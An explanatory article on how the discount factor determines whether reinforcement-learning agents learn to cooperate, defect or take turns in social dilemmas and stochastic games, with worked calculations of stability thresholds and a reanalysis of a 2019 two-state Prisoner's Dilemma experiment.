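# How the Discount Factor Decides Whether Reinforcement-Learning Agents Cooperate in Social Dilemmas

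## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the discount factor

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards. Its discount factor, γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards count, and is at least 0 but less than 1. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. In several such dilemmas, agents with a low discount factor settle on mutual selfishness, while agents with a discount factor above a critical value can reach outcomes that give everyone higher rewards.

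*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) found such a critical value in a small two-state game. Simulations in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) are consistent with this. Agents on a square grid played against their neighbours, and cooperation became negligible at every neighbourhood size once γ fell to 0.7 or below. The critical value depends on the game and the learning rule, so 0.7 is specific to that set-up. Agents above the critical value sometimes still defect.

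### The dilemma

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (reward), and if both defect, each gets P (punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Against a cooperator, a player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating.

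Authors often add the condition 2R > S + T, which gives steady cooperation a higher payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, also include some games in which defection is not always the better choice, such as the Stag Hunt, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. Cooperation is harder to explain under the older, narrower definition, in which an individual always does better by defecting.

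The donation game is a special case with only two parameters, which makes the algebra easier. A cooperator gives up a payoff of c to give the other player a payoff of b, where b > c > 0. Defecting changes neither player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

So R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. A player gets c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

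### Games that change as agents play them

In an ordinary repeated game, the payoffs stay the same from round to round. In a fishery, they change because this year's catch affects next year's stock. A stochastic game can model this. It has several states, and the agents' joint action determines the rewards and the probability of moving to each state next. Those probabilities make up the game's transition structure.

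Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse a two-state donation game that can be pictured as two fishing boats sharing a bay that is either rich or depleted. Holding back lowers a boat's own payoff by 1 in either state, and raises the other boat's payoff by 5 when the bay is rich but only 2 when it is depleted. The bay is rich next season if both boats hold back, and depleted if either takes all it can. Within any single season, a boat does better by taking all it can, so any reason to hold back has to come from later seasons.

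A state can be a record of past play rather than a physical condition. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the state is what the two players did in the last round. This gives four states with the same payoffs, and it lets a player respond differently to an opponent who just defected than to one who just cooperated.

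An agent's policy is its probability of taking each action in each state. (Barfuss and colleagues avoid the word because it suggests deliberate choice, and their agents start out knowing neither the payoffs nor the transition structure.) What the agent tries to maximise is its return, the discounted sum of its rewards r from now on:

G = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

The factor (1 − γ) in front keeps the return on the same scale as a single reward, so a boat that earns 4 every season has a return of 4 at any discount factor. Many authors, including Geng and colleagues, leave it out, and the same boat's return is then 8 at γ = 0.5 and 40 at γ = 0.9. Omitting the factor does not change which action is best, but it can affect behaviour when an agent's exploration depends on the size of its estimates.

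The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is an agent's estimate of the return from taking that action there and then following its policy. The true value satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to (1 − γ) times the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The learning rules below all use this recursion to update Q-values before later rewards arrive, with the agent's own estimate of the next state's value in place of those rewards.

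### Three learning rules

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, receives reward r and finds itself in state s′. Q-learning changes one entry in the agent's table of estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[(1 − γ)r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here b runs over the actions available in s′. The first two terms in the brackets form a new estimate from what has just happened, and the third subtracts the old one. The agent moves its table entry a fraction α of the way from the old estimate to the new one. Q-learning values the next state by the highest estimate among its actions, even if the agent then takes a different action.

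SARSA uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[(1 − γ)r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA is named after the sequence used in each update: state, action, reward, state, action. If a SARSA agent sometimes explores, its value estimates account for the reward it will lose through its own future exploration.

Actor-critic learning keeps two tables. The critic holds a value V(s) for each state, and the actor holds a preference for each action, which determines behaviour. One error term corrects both:

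error = (1 − γ)r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α × error

preference(s, a) ← preference(s, a) + α × error

The action becomes more likely if the outcome was better than the critic expected. Barfuss and colleagues use this version; Geng and colleagues let the critic learn much faster than the actor.

The three update rules differ little in a single step, as an example with invented numbers shows. One boat in the rich bay grabs the fish while the other holds back. The boat that grabs earns 5, and the bay becomes depleted. Suppose γ = 0.5, α = 0.1, and the old estimate for grabbing is 4. In the depleted bay, the estimates are 1 for holding back and 0.5 for grabbing. Q-learning forms the new estimate 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, and the table entry drops from 4 to 3.9. Under SARSA, if the boat grabs again next season, the new estimate is 2.75 and the entry drops to 3.875. An actor-critic learner whose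 critic values the rich bay at 3 and the depleted one at 0.8 gets an error of −0.1, and its preference for grabbing falls by 0.01.

The learning rate α mostly affects how fast agents learn. Barfuss and colleagues found that within limits this is its only effect, although a high rate can make agents overshoot an outcome and circle around it without settling. However, in the grid simulations of *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, a higher learning rate lowered peak cooperation among agents with few neighbours and raised it among agents with many.

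An agent also has to try actions that look worse, or it would never find out that it was wrong about them. Under ε-greedy choice, it takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, an agent that has learned to cooperate still defects in 5% of rounds, because it picks at random in 10% of rounds and half of those picks are defection. This rate is the same however far apart the two actions' estimated values are.

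Under softmax choice, the gap between Q-values does matter. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β is the intensity of choice. At β = 5, an agent with two actions chooses the one with the higher Q-value about 73% of the time if the gap is 0.2, and about 99% of the time if the gap is 1. Unlike a high ε, a high β means little exploration. The effect of β also depends on the size of the payoffs, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The same β can therefore produce very different amounts of exploration in two games.

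### What the discount factor does

A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now.

| γ | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 10 |

The last column gives the horizon, which is the sum of all the weights, counting the present as 1. It shows roughly how many steps matter to the agent. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) does the reverse, choosing a horizon τ and setting γ = 1 − 1/τ. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten rewards carry about 65% of the total weight and later rewards carry the other 35%. The horizon also grows much faster as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens it from 2 steps to 10, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens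 it to 100.

In the fishery example, if the boat's experience and the other estimates stay the same, Q-learning's new estimate for grabbing the fish is 4.6 at γ = 0.1, 3 at γ = 0.5 and 1.4 at γ = 0.9. Researchers often call a high discount factor "farsightedness", which is a bit misleading. A Q-learner at γ = 0.99 has the same kind of table as one at γ = 0.1 and can't predict or plan any better. It only gives more weight to its estimate of the next state.

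The discount factor γ can be interpreted in at least three ways: as a preference about time, as a model of an unknown stopping time, or as an aid to stable learning. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) mentions all three.

Economists usually use the discount factor to describe a preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the agent's willingness to trade present for future consumption. It also corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, so γ = 0.9 means about 11%. A constant γ describes people only approximately. Someone may take $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow but prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365 days, and no single value of γ can produce both choices.

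Under the continuation reading, the agent is perfectly patient but the game may stop. If the game ends after each round with probability 1 − γ, the expected total of undiscounted rewards equals the discounted sum (without the factor in front), and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − γ), which is again the effective horizon. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that because γ is the same in every state and after every action, it misdescribes games whose end depends on what the agents do. For example, if a fishery closes because the boats emptied it, the closure should be modeled in the transition structure.

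Engineers often treat γ as a training setting. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and helps the estimates converge, but values near 1 make updates noisy and training slow, which is partly why Meylahn and Schäfer stopped at 0.85 in their main simulations. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a number in a configuration file can therefore determine whether cooperation is an equilibrium. An engineer who lowers γ to stabilize training could unintentionally cause a group of agents to defect.

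The arithmetic is the same under all three readings of the discount factor, so a threshold derived under one holds under the others. The way to raise the discount factor depends on the reading: finding more patient agents, making their encounters last longer, or changing a setting in the configuration file.

### Two thresholds

"The critical discount factor" can mean two things, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

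The stability threshold is the discount factor above which a cooperative policy, once reached, is each learner's best reply and therefore persists. It can be found without running any learners, by assuming that everyone already cooperates, calculating the returns, and checking whether anyone would gain by switching. Geng and colleagues proved that this check is enough for ε-greedy Q-learning and actor-critic learning. They showed that if every action in the cooperative policy is strictly better than its alternatives, learning brings the agents back to that policy after small disturbances.

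The selection threshold is the discount factor above which learners with a given start and given settings end up cooperating. It can be much higher than the discount factor at which cooperation becomes stable, because mutual defection may be stable too. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Each stable outcome then has its own basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it, so where the agents begin can matter as much as γ. In the 2019 experiment, there was no critical discount factor when agents started at exactly even odds, but there was one when the start was shifted by one hundredth.

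Garrido-Merchán runs the two together at one point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation from γ = 1/2 upwards, and he concludes that an experiment reporting defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured this threshold and not a property of the algorithm. That seems too quick. The game alone can explain the defection at 0.4. It cannot explain the cooperation at 0.6, where mutual defection is still an equilibrium and something about the learners must have steered them away from it. (He makes much the same point himself a page earlier, where he treats cooperation rates as evidence about which equilibrium the learning rule selected.)

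The discount factor needed to make cooperation stable can be much lower than the one needed for cooperation to take up most of the time. An example is the donation game in which cooperating gives the other player b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, with players who remember one round. Under the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, a player cooperates if both made the same move last time and defects otherwise. With rare exploration, Geng and colleagues put the stability threshold for mutual play of this strategy at c/(b − c), which is 0.25. Meylahn and Schäfer consider agents that never stop exploring, and so keep drifting between cooperation and defection wherever they start. Their threshold for cooperation to take up most of the time reduces to 2c/(b − c), or 0.5, when exploration is rare, and is about 0.63 at an exploration rate of ε = 0.1.

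The formula is a heuristic based on how easily random fluctuations can move agents away from each strategy. It did well in simulations of 13,680 parameter combinations, with classification scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. At γ = 0.4 with little exploration, cooperation is already the best reply to cooperation, but the formula still predicts that the agents will spend most of their time defecting.

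## Why short-sighted learners ignore how their actions change the game

Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning all correct their estimates with an error of the same form:

error = (1 − γ) × current reward + γ × estimated value of the next state − old estimate

An agent's action affects its later rewards by changing which state comes next. The next state appears only in the second term, which is multiplied by γ, so everything the agent learns about the transition structure is weighted by γ. At γ = 0.1, the current reward has nine times the weight of the next state's value, and at γ = 0.9 the weights are reversed.

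When γ = 0, the discounted future value drops out of the update. The agent can still tell the states apart and learn a different behaviour in each, but it learns each one as a separate one-shot game. Suppose a fishing boat with γ = 0 keeps emptying a rich bay. It sees the depleted bay as often as a more patient boat that fishes the same way, and gets the same poor catches there. But it uses those catches only to learn how to act in the depleted bay, and doesn't lower the value it gives to overfishing the rich one.

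*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this separation in a two-state version of Matching Pennies. One player wins if two coins match, the other wins if they differ, and the players swap roles in the second state. The game moves to the other state whenever the first player shows heads. In simulations at γ = 0, the agents' policies in each state followed a closed loop, regardless of what the agents did in the other state. At γ = 0.5, the paths became more intricate because the value of each state affected behaviour in the other.

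### Averaging out the noise

Any single run of a learning algorithm is noisy because an agent's rewards depend on chance variation in what the others do and where the game goes next. Barfuss and colleagues removed this noise by working out the deterministic limit, in which agents gather unlimited experience between updates. In that limit, equations give everyone's next policy from everyone's current policy.

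Their agents use softmax choice, so the probability π(s, a) of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Adding α × error to a Q-value multiplies that exponential by exp(αβ × error), which gives a rule for updating the policy directly:

new π(s, a) = π(s, a) exp(αβ × error(s, a)) / Σ_b π(s, b) exp(αβ × error(s, b))

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding the same number to the error of every action in a state doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Several terms drop out below for this reason.

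The agents then learn in batches. They play K rounds without changing their policies, then average the errors for each action in each state over the rounds in which they took it. As K goes to infinity, the average reward becomes the expected reward R(s, a), given how the other agents currently behave, and the frequency of each next state becomes its probability T(s, a, s′). (These are not the payoffs R and T of the Prisoner's Dilemma.) This only works if the agents keep returning to every state, so it doesn't apply to a fishery that can close for good.

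Barfuss and colleagues next replace the agents' estimates of the next state's value with the true values under the current policies. They justify this by the infinite number of interactions, but averaging over those interactions isn't quite enough. Their batch update keeps the estimate of the next state's value fixed for the whole batch, so averaging can't correct an error in it. The agents' value estimates also have to become accurate before their behaviour changes.

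Geng and colleagues make that assumption explicit by having the critic learn much faster than the actor. In their Matching Pennies simulations without exploration, the critic's learning rate was 100,000 times the actor's. At γ = 0.5, the simulated paths stayed close to the solutions of the equations. At γ = 0.95, they were close at first but then diverged, because the learning had become chaotic and small differences grew.

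The old estimate is the last term to convert. Running softmax backwards gives Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(s, a) plus a constant that is the same for every action in the state, so the constant drops out. An actor-critic learner's old estimate is V(s), which doesn't depend on the action at all, so the whole term drops out. The errors become:

| Rule | Error for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | (1 − γ)R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′) − (1/β) log π(s, a) |
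| **SARSA** | (1 − γ)R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) − (1/β) log π(s, a) |
| **Actor-critic** | (1 − γ)R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) |

The sums run over the possible next states s′. V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policies, and max Q(s′) is the highest Q-value in that state. In every row, γ multiplies the transition probabilities and 1 − γ multiplies the reward.

The logarithm makes a larger difference than how each rule values the next state. The log of a probability is negative, so subtracting it raises the error, especially for rare actions. At β = 5, an action with a probability of 1% gets a bonus of 0.92, and one with a probability of 99% gets 0.002. Barfuss and colleagues call this forgetting because it pulls Q-learners and SARSA learners back towards choosing all actions with equal probability.

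Actor-critic learners have no such pull, and their action probabilities can reach exactly 0 or 1. They then stay there, because the update multiplies the old probability, and a probability of zero remains zero. In one Matching Pennies run, an actor-critic agent played one action with certainty and lost every round, although its error favoured the other action. As β grows, the logarithm term shrinks and SARSA behaves increasingly like actor-critic learning.

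*Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* relates both rules to evolution. Actor-critic learning corresponds to the replicator equation, in which strategies that do better than average spread, and SARSA corresponds to the same equation with mutation added. According to the paper, noise-free equations are still useful for studying real, noisy learners because in the long run the noisy system stays mostly near the stable resting points of the noise-free one.

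How well this works depends on the batch size. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) reports that the equations matched simulations with batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds but not with smaller ones, a comparison it takes from *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* (Barfuss, 2021). An agent that updates after every round is a different kind of learner, and the equations can be badly wrong about its behavior.

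### What a state is worth

The errors still contain the value of the next state, which also depends on γ. Let R be the list of expected rewards, one for each state, and T the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, both under everyone's current policies. The Bellman equation for all the states at once is

V = (1 − γ)R + γTV

and solving it for V gives

V = (1 − γ)(I − γT)⁻¹R

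where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every γ below 1. Expanding it shows what it contains:

V = (1 − γ)(R + γTR + γ²T²R + γ³T³R + …)

Each TᵏR is the list of expected rewards k steps ahead. As γ goes to 0, only the first term remains, so V = R and each state's value is its immediate reward. As γ goes to 1, the weights spread over a very long future, so the starting state stops mattering and every state's value approaches the same long-run average reward.

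Barfuss and colleagues point out a related identity. If σ is the share of time the agents spend in each state, then σ · V = σ · R for every discount factor γ. This follows from multiplying the Bellman equation by σ and using σT = σ. So when the policies are fixed, γ affects how value is divided among the states but not the average value.

### When restraint pays

Suppose an agent in a good state receives a reward of 4 per step if it shows restraint, and the state then persists with probability 0.9. If the agent drops restraint for one step, it receives 5, but the good state persists with probability only 0.4. A bad state gives a reward of 0 and persists with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does. Restraint in the good state therefore lowers the immediate reward by 1 and raises the chance of staying there by 0.5.

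To find the gain, compare being in the good state next step with being in the bad one. The good state pays 4 more at that step. One step later, the agent that started in the good state is there with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so a fraction 0.8 of the advantage remains. The fraction is 0.64 after another step, and so on. Seen from the next step, the whole advantage is

4(1 + 0.8γ + 0.64γ² + …) = 4/(1 − 0.8γ)

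Restraint raises the chance of getting this advantage by 0.5, and the advantage starts one step from now, so

future gain = γ × 0.5 × 4/(1 − 0.8γ) = 2γ/(1 − 0.8γ)

The gain equals the cost of 1 when 2γ = 1 − 0.8γ, which is at γ = 1/2.8, or about 0.36.

| γ | Value of good state | Value of bad state | Future gain from restraint (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.96 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
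| 0.36 | 3.80 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 1.29 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 9.5 |

The two value columns come from the matrix formula. As γ rises, both values approach 2, the long-run average, so the states become more alike even as restraint becomes more worthwhile. Both can happen because the values include the factor 1 − γ, whereas the last column is in units of immediate reward. At γ = 0.9 the values differ by 1.43, and restraint gains 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.43 = 0.64. The factor 1 − γ also shrinks the immediate reward that restraint gives up from 1 to 0.1, so the gain is 6.4 times the loss.

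The same algebra works for other numbers. If restraint costs c and raises the chance of staying by p, the good state pays Δ more, and a fraction λ of the advantage survives each step, the break-even point is

γ = c/(pΔ + λc)

Raising the cost of restraint to 5 would raise the threshold in the example from 0.36 to 0.83, and at a cost of 10 or more no discount factor below 1 would be enough. The persistence of the states matters much more when this cost is high. If none of the advantage lasted beyond one step (λ = 0), the threshold would be 0.5 at a cost of 1, but at a cost of 5 no discount factor below 1 would be enough, because the advantage would disappear before it made up for the cost.

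Suppose an actor-critic learner with αβ = 1 is initially equally likely to choose restraint or grabbing in the good state. At γ = 0.1, the error for restraint is 0.69 lower than the error for grabbing, and one update cuts the probability of restraint from 50% to 33%. At γ = 0.9, the error for restraint is 0.30 higher, and one update raises the probability to 57%. Further updates move the probability towards 0% at γ = 0.1 and towards 100% at γ = 0.9. A SARSA learner with β = 5 moves in the same directions but stops at about 3% and 92%, because of the logarithm term.

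This example has only one threshold because only one agent is learning. The break-even point for a single act of restraint would still be 0.36 if the agent planned to grab in every later step. With several learners, p and Δ depend on what the others currently do, so restraint may be worthwhile only when the others also show it. The game can therefore have two stable outcomes at the same discount factor.

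### Why a single state is not enough

Now suppose there is only one state and the agents have no memory. Every action leads back to the same state, so the term γ × value of the next state is the same for all of them. It drops out of the policy update like any other constant, and what remains of the Q-learning or SARSA error is

(1 − γ)R(a) − (1/β) log π(a)

Goll and colleagues derive the cancellation for Q-learning without the factor 1 − γ, and in their version the discount factor disappears completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with β = 1, the batch equations settle at about 23% cooperation whatever γ is, and this remaining cooperation comes from exploration.

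When rewards are multiplied by 1 − γ, as in Barfuss and colleagues' equations, γ still has a limited effect. Shrinking every reward this way acts like lowering β, so a higher discount factor makes choices more random. At γ = 0.8, the same game settles at about 43% cooperation. Cooperation rises with γ but can never pass 50%, and defection is always the better action. For an actor-critic learner, the factor 1 − γ changes only the speed of learning.

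Some cooperation can appear in a one-state game for other reasons. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues analyse ε-greedy Q-learners in a one-shot donation game, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If the agents start with high enough Q-values and explore little, their Q-values for cooperating and defecting can stay close to equal, and they cooperate more often than they defect. This happens when ε < 1 − √(c/b), or below about 0.29 for b = 2 and c = 1. The condition doesn't contain γ, and Geng and colleagues attribute the effect to insufficient exploration.

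The cancellation also depends on batch learning. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it has just taken, and γ then affects its behaviour even when there is only one state.

Adding states lets γ favour cooperation only if an agent's own action changes the chances of reaching states that differ in value. If the weather switches a fishery between good and bad years regardless of what the boats do, the second term is again the same for every action within each state. Two-state Matching Pennies is an intermediate case, because only the first player's move affects which state comes next. In the deterministic limit, the second player's choices respond only to immediate rewards, even at γ = 0.99, while the first player's also take future rewards into account.

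Memory can also provide such states. Garrido-Merchán describes a game with one state as a repeated game in which players can use only stationary strategies, which act with the same probabilities every round whatever has happened. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such strategies can sustain only mutual defection, but one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation.

For example, an opponent may copy the player's last move. The player is then in one of two states, with the opponent about to either cooperate or defect, and the player's action determines the next state. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.6, the first state is worth 7.81 and the second 4.69 if the player responds optimally (values not multiplied by 1 − γ). Defecting now lowers the value of the player's next state by the difference, and γ determines how much that loss counts.

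## The experiment that found a critical discount factor

In 2019, Barfuss and colleagues studied a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents don't remember past moves, so they can't reward or punish each other for them. But their actions affect which state comes next, so the discount factor can change what they learn.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 each | 4 each |
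| **Both defect** | 2 each | 1 each |
| **Only one defects** | 10 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 10 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator |
| **Chance of changing state after matching actions** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Chance of changing state after opposite actions** | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In both states, an agent gets a higher immediate reward by defecting, whatever the other agent does. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection differ slightly between the states, but these differences matter less than the rule for moving between states. The state usually stays the same when the agents act alike and usually changes when they act differently. Barfuss and colleagues took the game from earlier work and admit that this rule is somewhat artificial.

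### Why the best outcome is taking turns

If both agents always defect, the game spends half its time in each state and they average a reward of 1.5 per step. If both always cooperate, they average 3.5. They can do better by taking turns defecting. For example, agent 1 can cooperate in state 1 and defect in state 2, while agent 2 does the opposite. Their actions then never match, so the state changes on 90% of steps. Each agent gets 10 in one state and 0 in the other, for an average of 5.

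Taking turns yields a higher payoff than mutual cooperation because the game violates the condition 2R > S + T in both states. Two cooperators get a total of 6 in state 1 and 8 in state 2, but a defector and a cooperator get a total of 10. Barfuss and colleagues note this and describe the game as more of a coordination problem than a cooperation problem, in which the state signals whose turn it is.

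No discount factor can make steady mutual cooperation self-enforcing in this game. If both agents always cooperate, one that defects in state 1 increases both its immediate and future rewards, because it gains 7 immediately and makes the game more likely to move to state 2, where mutual cooperation gives a higher reward. The critical discount factor in this experiment is therefore the one at which agents start taking turns. Taking turns still requires a sacrifice, because the agent whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 when it could get 1 or 2 by defecting.

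In *Switching Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, Vrancx, Tuyls and colleagues (2008) had already studied the same game with all payoffs divided by ten. Their agents maximised long-run average reward without discounting, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. The researchers found that the only equilibria without randomisation were the two ways of taking turns, which differ in who cooperates in which state.

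They also showed that long-run rewards can change the incentives within a state, so that state 1 is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose agents 1 and 2 cooperate in state 2 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, and agent 1 defects in state 1. On the 2019 payoff scale, agent 2 averages 3.9 per step if it cooperates in state 1 and 2.6 if it defects there. Agent 2 loses 2 immediately by cooperating with a defector, but it quickly reaches state 2, where it often exploits agent 1.

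When both simulated agents learned in both states, their behaviour in one state first moved towards mutual defection. It then turned sharply towards one agent cooperating and the other defecting, because what they had learned in the other state had changed the incentives. The agents were ordinary noisy learners, so turn-taking does not arise only in noise-free equations.

### What happened as the discount factor rose

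Barfuss and colleagues varied γ in the noise-free versions of Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning, with the learning rate α set to 0.2 and the intensity of choice β set to 5. For each value of γ, they ran the equations for 5,000 steps and then plotted the agents' behaviour over the next 1,000.

The experiment used two starting points. In the first, both agents cooperated with probability 0.5 in both states. In the second, agent 1 cooperated with probability 0.51 in state 1 and 0.49 in state 2, while agent 2 cooperated with probability 0.49 in state 1 and 0.51 in state 2. Only the second starting point produced a critical discount factor.

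From that start, all three kinds of learner defected in both states at low γ. Above a critical value, they moved towards taking turns, with agent 1 cooperating in state 1 and agent 2 in state 2. The critical values appear in a plot but not in the paper's text. The paper's public code, *wbarfuss/DetRL* (2018), can be used to recompute them.

Actor-critic agents cooperated with probability 1 when it was their turn to cooperate, SARSA agents did so less often, and Q-learners least often. Q-learners and SARSA agents also cooperated less as γ rose further towards 1.

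Actor-critic learners changed in two steps as γ rose. First, agent 2 went from never cooperating in state 2 to always cooperating there, while agent 1 still defected in both states. At a slightly higher γ, agent 1 also started cooperating in state 1. Between these two values of γ, agent 1 exploited agent 2 in state 2 without cooperating in return in state 1.

Barfuss and colleagues also looked more closely at γ = 0.45, using two other starting points and learning rates of 0.02 and 0.8. When they averaged over all possible behaviour in the other state, learning pushed all three kinds of agent towards defection. Individual runs often ended elsewhere:

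| Learner | Outcome at γ = 0.45 |
|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | Average rewards clearly below 5; one run at the high learning rate circled without settling |
| **SARSA** | Average rewards of almost 5 from both starts |
| **Actor-critic** | Taking turns perfectly from one start, defecting in both states from the other |

The actor-critic runs ended with an average of either 5 or 1.5, depending only on the starting point. The learning rate made no difference. SARSA was more reliable than actor-critic in these runs, coming close to 5 from both starting points. The paper concludes that actor-critic learners found the best-paid outcome in more cases than Q-learners or SARSA learners. That is true of perfect turn-taking, which the other two can't reach because they keep exploring.

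### Calculating the thresholds

An outcome is self-enforcing if neither agent can gain by changing its action in either state. The payoffs are enough to work out when this is true of taking turns and of mutual defection, although Barfuss and colleagues don't do this calculation. The break-even formula for restraint applies here too:

γ = c/(pΔ + λc)

As before, c is the immediate payoff lost by cooperating, p is the increase in the chance of reaching the better state, Δ is that state's extra payoff, and λ is the fraction of the advantage that remains after each step.

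Suppose the agents are taking turns, and agent 1 is in state 1, where it should cooperate. It gets 0 by cooperating and would get 2 by defecting, so c = 2. If it cooperates, the agents' actions are opposite and the state changes with probability 0.9. If it defects, their actions match and the state changes with probability 0.1, so p = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In state 2 it will get 10, compared with 0 in state 1, so Δ = 10.

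The advantage of being in state 2 reverses at each step, because an agent whose turn it is to exploit now will probably be exploited next. This makes λ = −0.8. The future gain from cooperating is then 8γ/(1 + 0.8γ), which equals the loss of 2 when γ = 5/16, or about 0.31.

Agent 2 faces the same choice in state 2, but gives up only 1 by cooperating, because mutual defection gives a smaller reward there. Its break-even point is 5/36, or about 0.14. Taking turns needs both agents to cooperate when it is their turn, so the threshold is the higher of the two agents' break-even points. The agent whose turn it is to defect has no reason to cooperate at any γ, because it would give up at least 6, and keeping the favourable state for longer is worth at most 4.4.

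The calculation for mutual defection starts from state 2, where both agents get 1. An agent that cooperates there gets 0 but raises its chance of moving to state 1 by 0.8, and under mutual defection each agent gets 2 in state 1. The agents' moves match after that, so they tend to stay in the same state and the advantage lasts, with λ = 0.8. The future gain is 0.8γ/(1 − 0.8γ), which equals the immediate loss of 1 at γ = 5/8, or 0.625. In state 1, an agent that cooperates gives up 2 and makes a move to the worse state more likely, so it never gains by cooperating there.

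| Choice | c | Δ | λ | Cooperating pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in state 1, taking turns | 2 | 10 | −0.8 | 5/16 ≈ 0.31 |
| Agent 2 in state 2, taking turns | 1 | 10 | −0.8 | 5/36 ≈ 0.14 |
| Either agent in state 2, both always defecting | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

Taking turns is therefore self-enforcing when the discount factor is above 5/16, and mutual defection is self-enforcing when it is below 5/8, so both are self-enforcing between these values. This analysis assumes no exploration, so it applies best to actor-critic learners, for which Geng and colleagues proved that this kind of check is enough.

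The actor-critic runs at γ = 0.45 fit the calculation. At that value, an agent taking turns gives up 2 in state 1 and gains 2.65 later, so it keeps cooperating there. If both agents always defect, an agent that gives up 1 in state 2 gains only 0.56 later, so it keeps defecting. Both outcomes are stable, and each run ended in one of them.

The calculation also agrees with the undiscounted results of Vrancx and colleagues. As γ approaches 1, it passes 5/8, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

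It also suggests why actor-critic learners changed in two steps. In the intermediate outcome, agent 2 cooperates in state 2 while agent 1 always defects. This outcome isn't self-enforcing at any discount factor, because agent 2 would prefer to defect in state 2 unless γ is above 5/8, and agent 1 would prefer to cooperate in state 1 once γ is above 5/16. The learners probably got stuck there because an actor-critic learner can't recover an action whose probability has reached zero.

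Suppose γ = 0.63 and both agents have learned to defect almost always. Agent 2 would now benefit slightly from cooperating in state 2, but its odds of doing so rise by only about 0.6% per update, while agent 1's probability of cooperating in state 1 falls by about two-thirds per update. After roughly 650 updates, agent 1's probability is too small for a standard floating-point number and gets rounded to zero. When agent 2 eventually starts cooperating in state 2, agent 1 would gain by cooperating in state 1 but no longer can. At a slightly higher γ, agent 2 starts cooperating early enough that agent 1 can still do so too.

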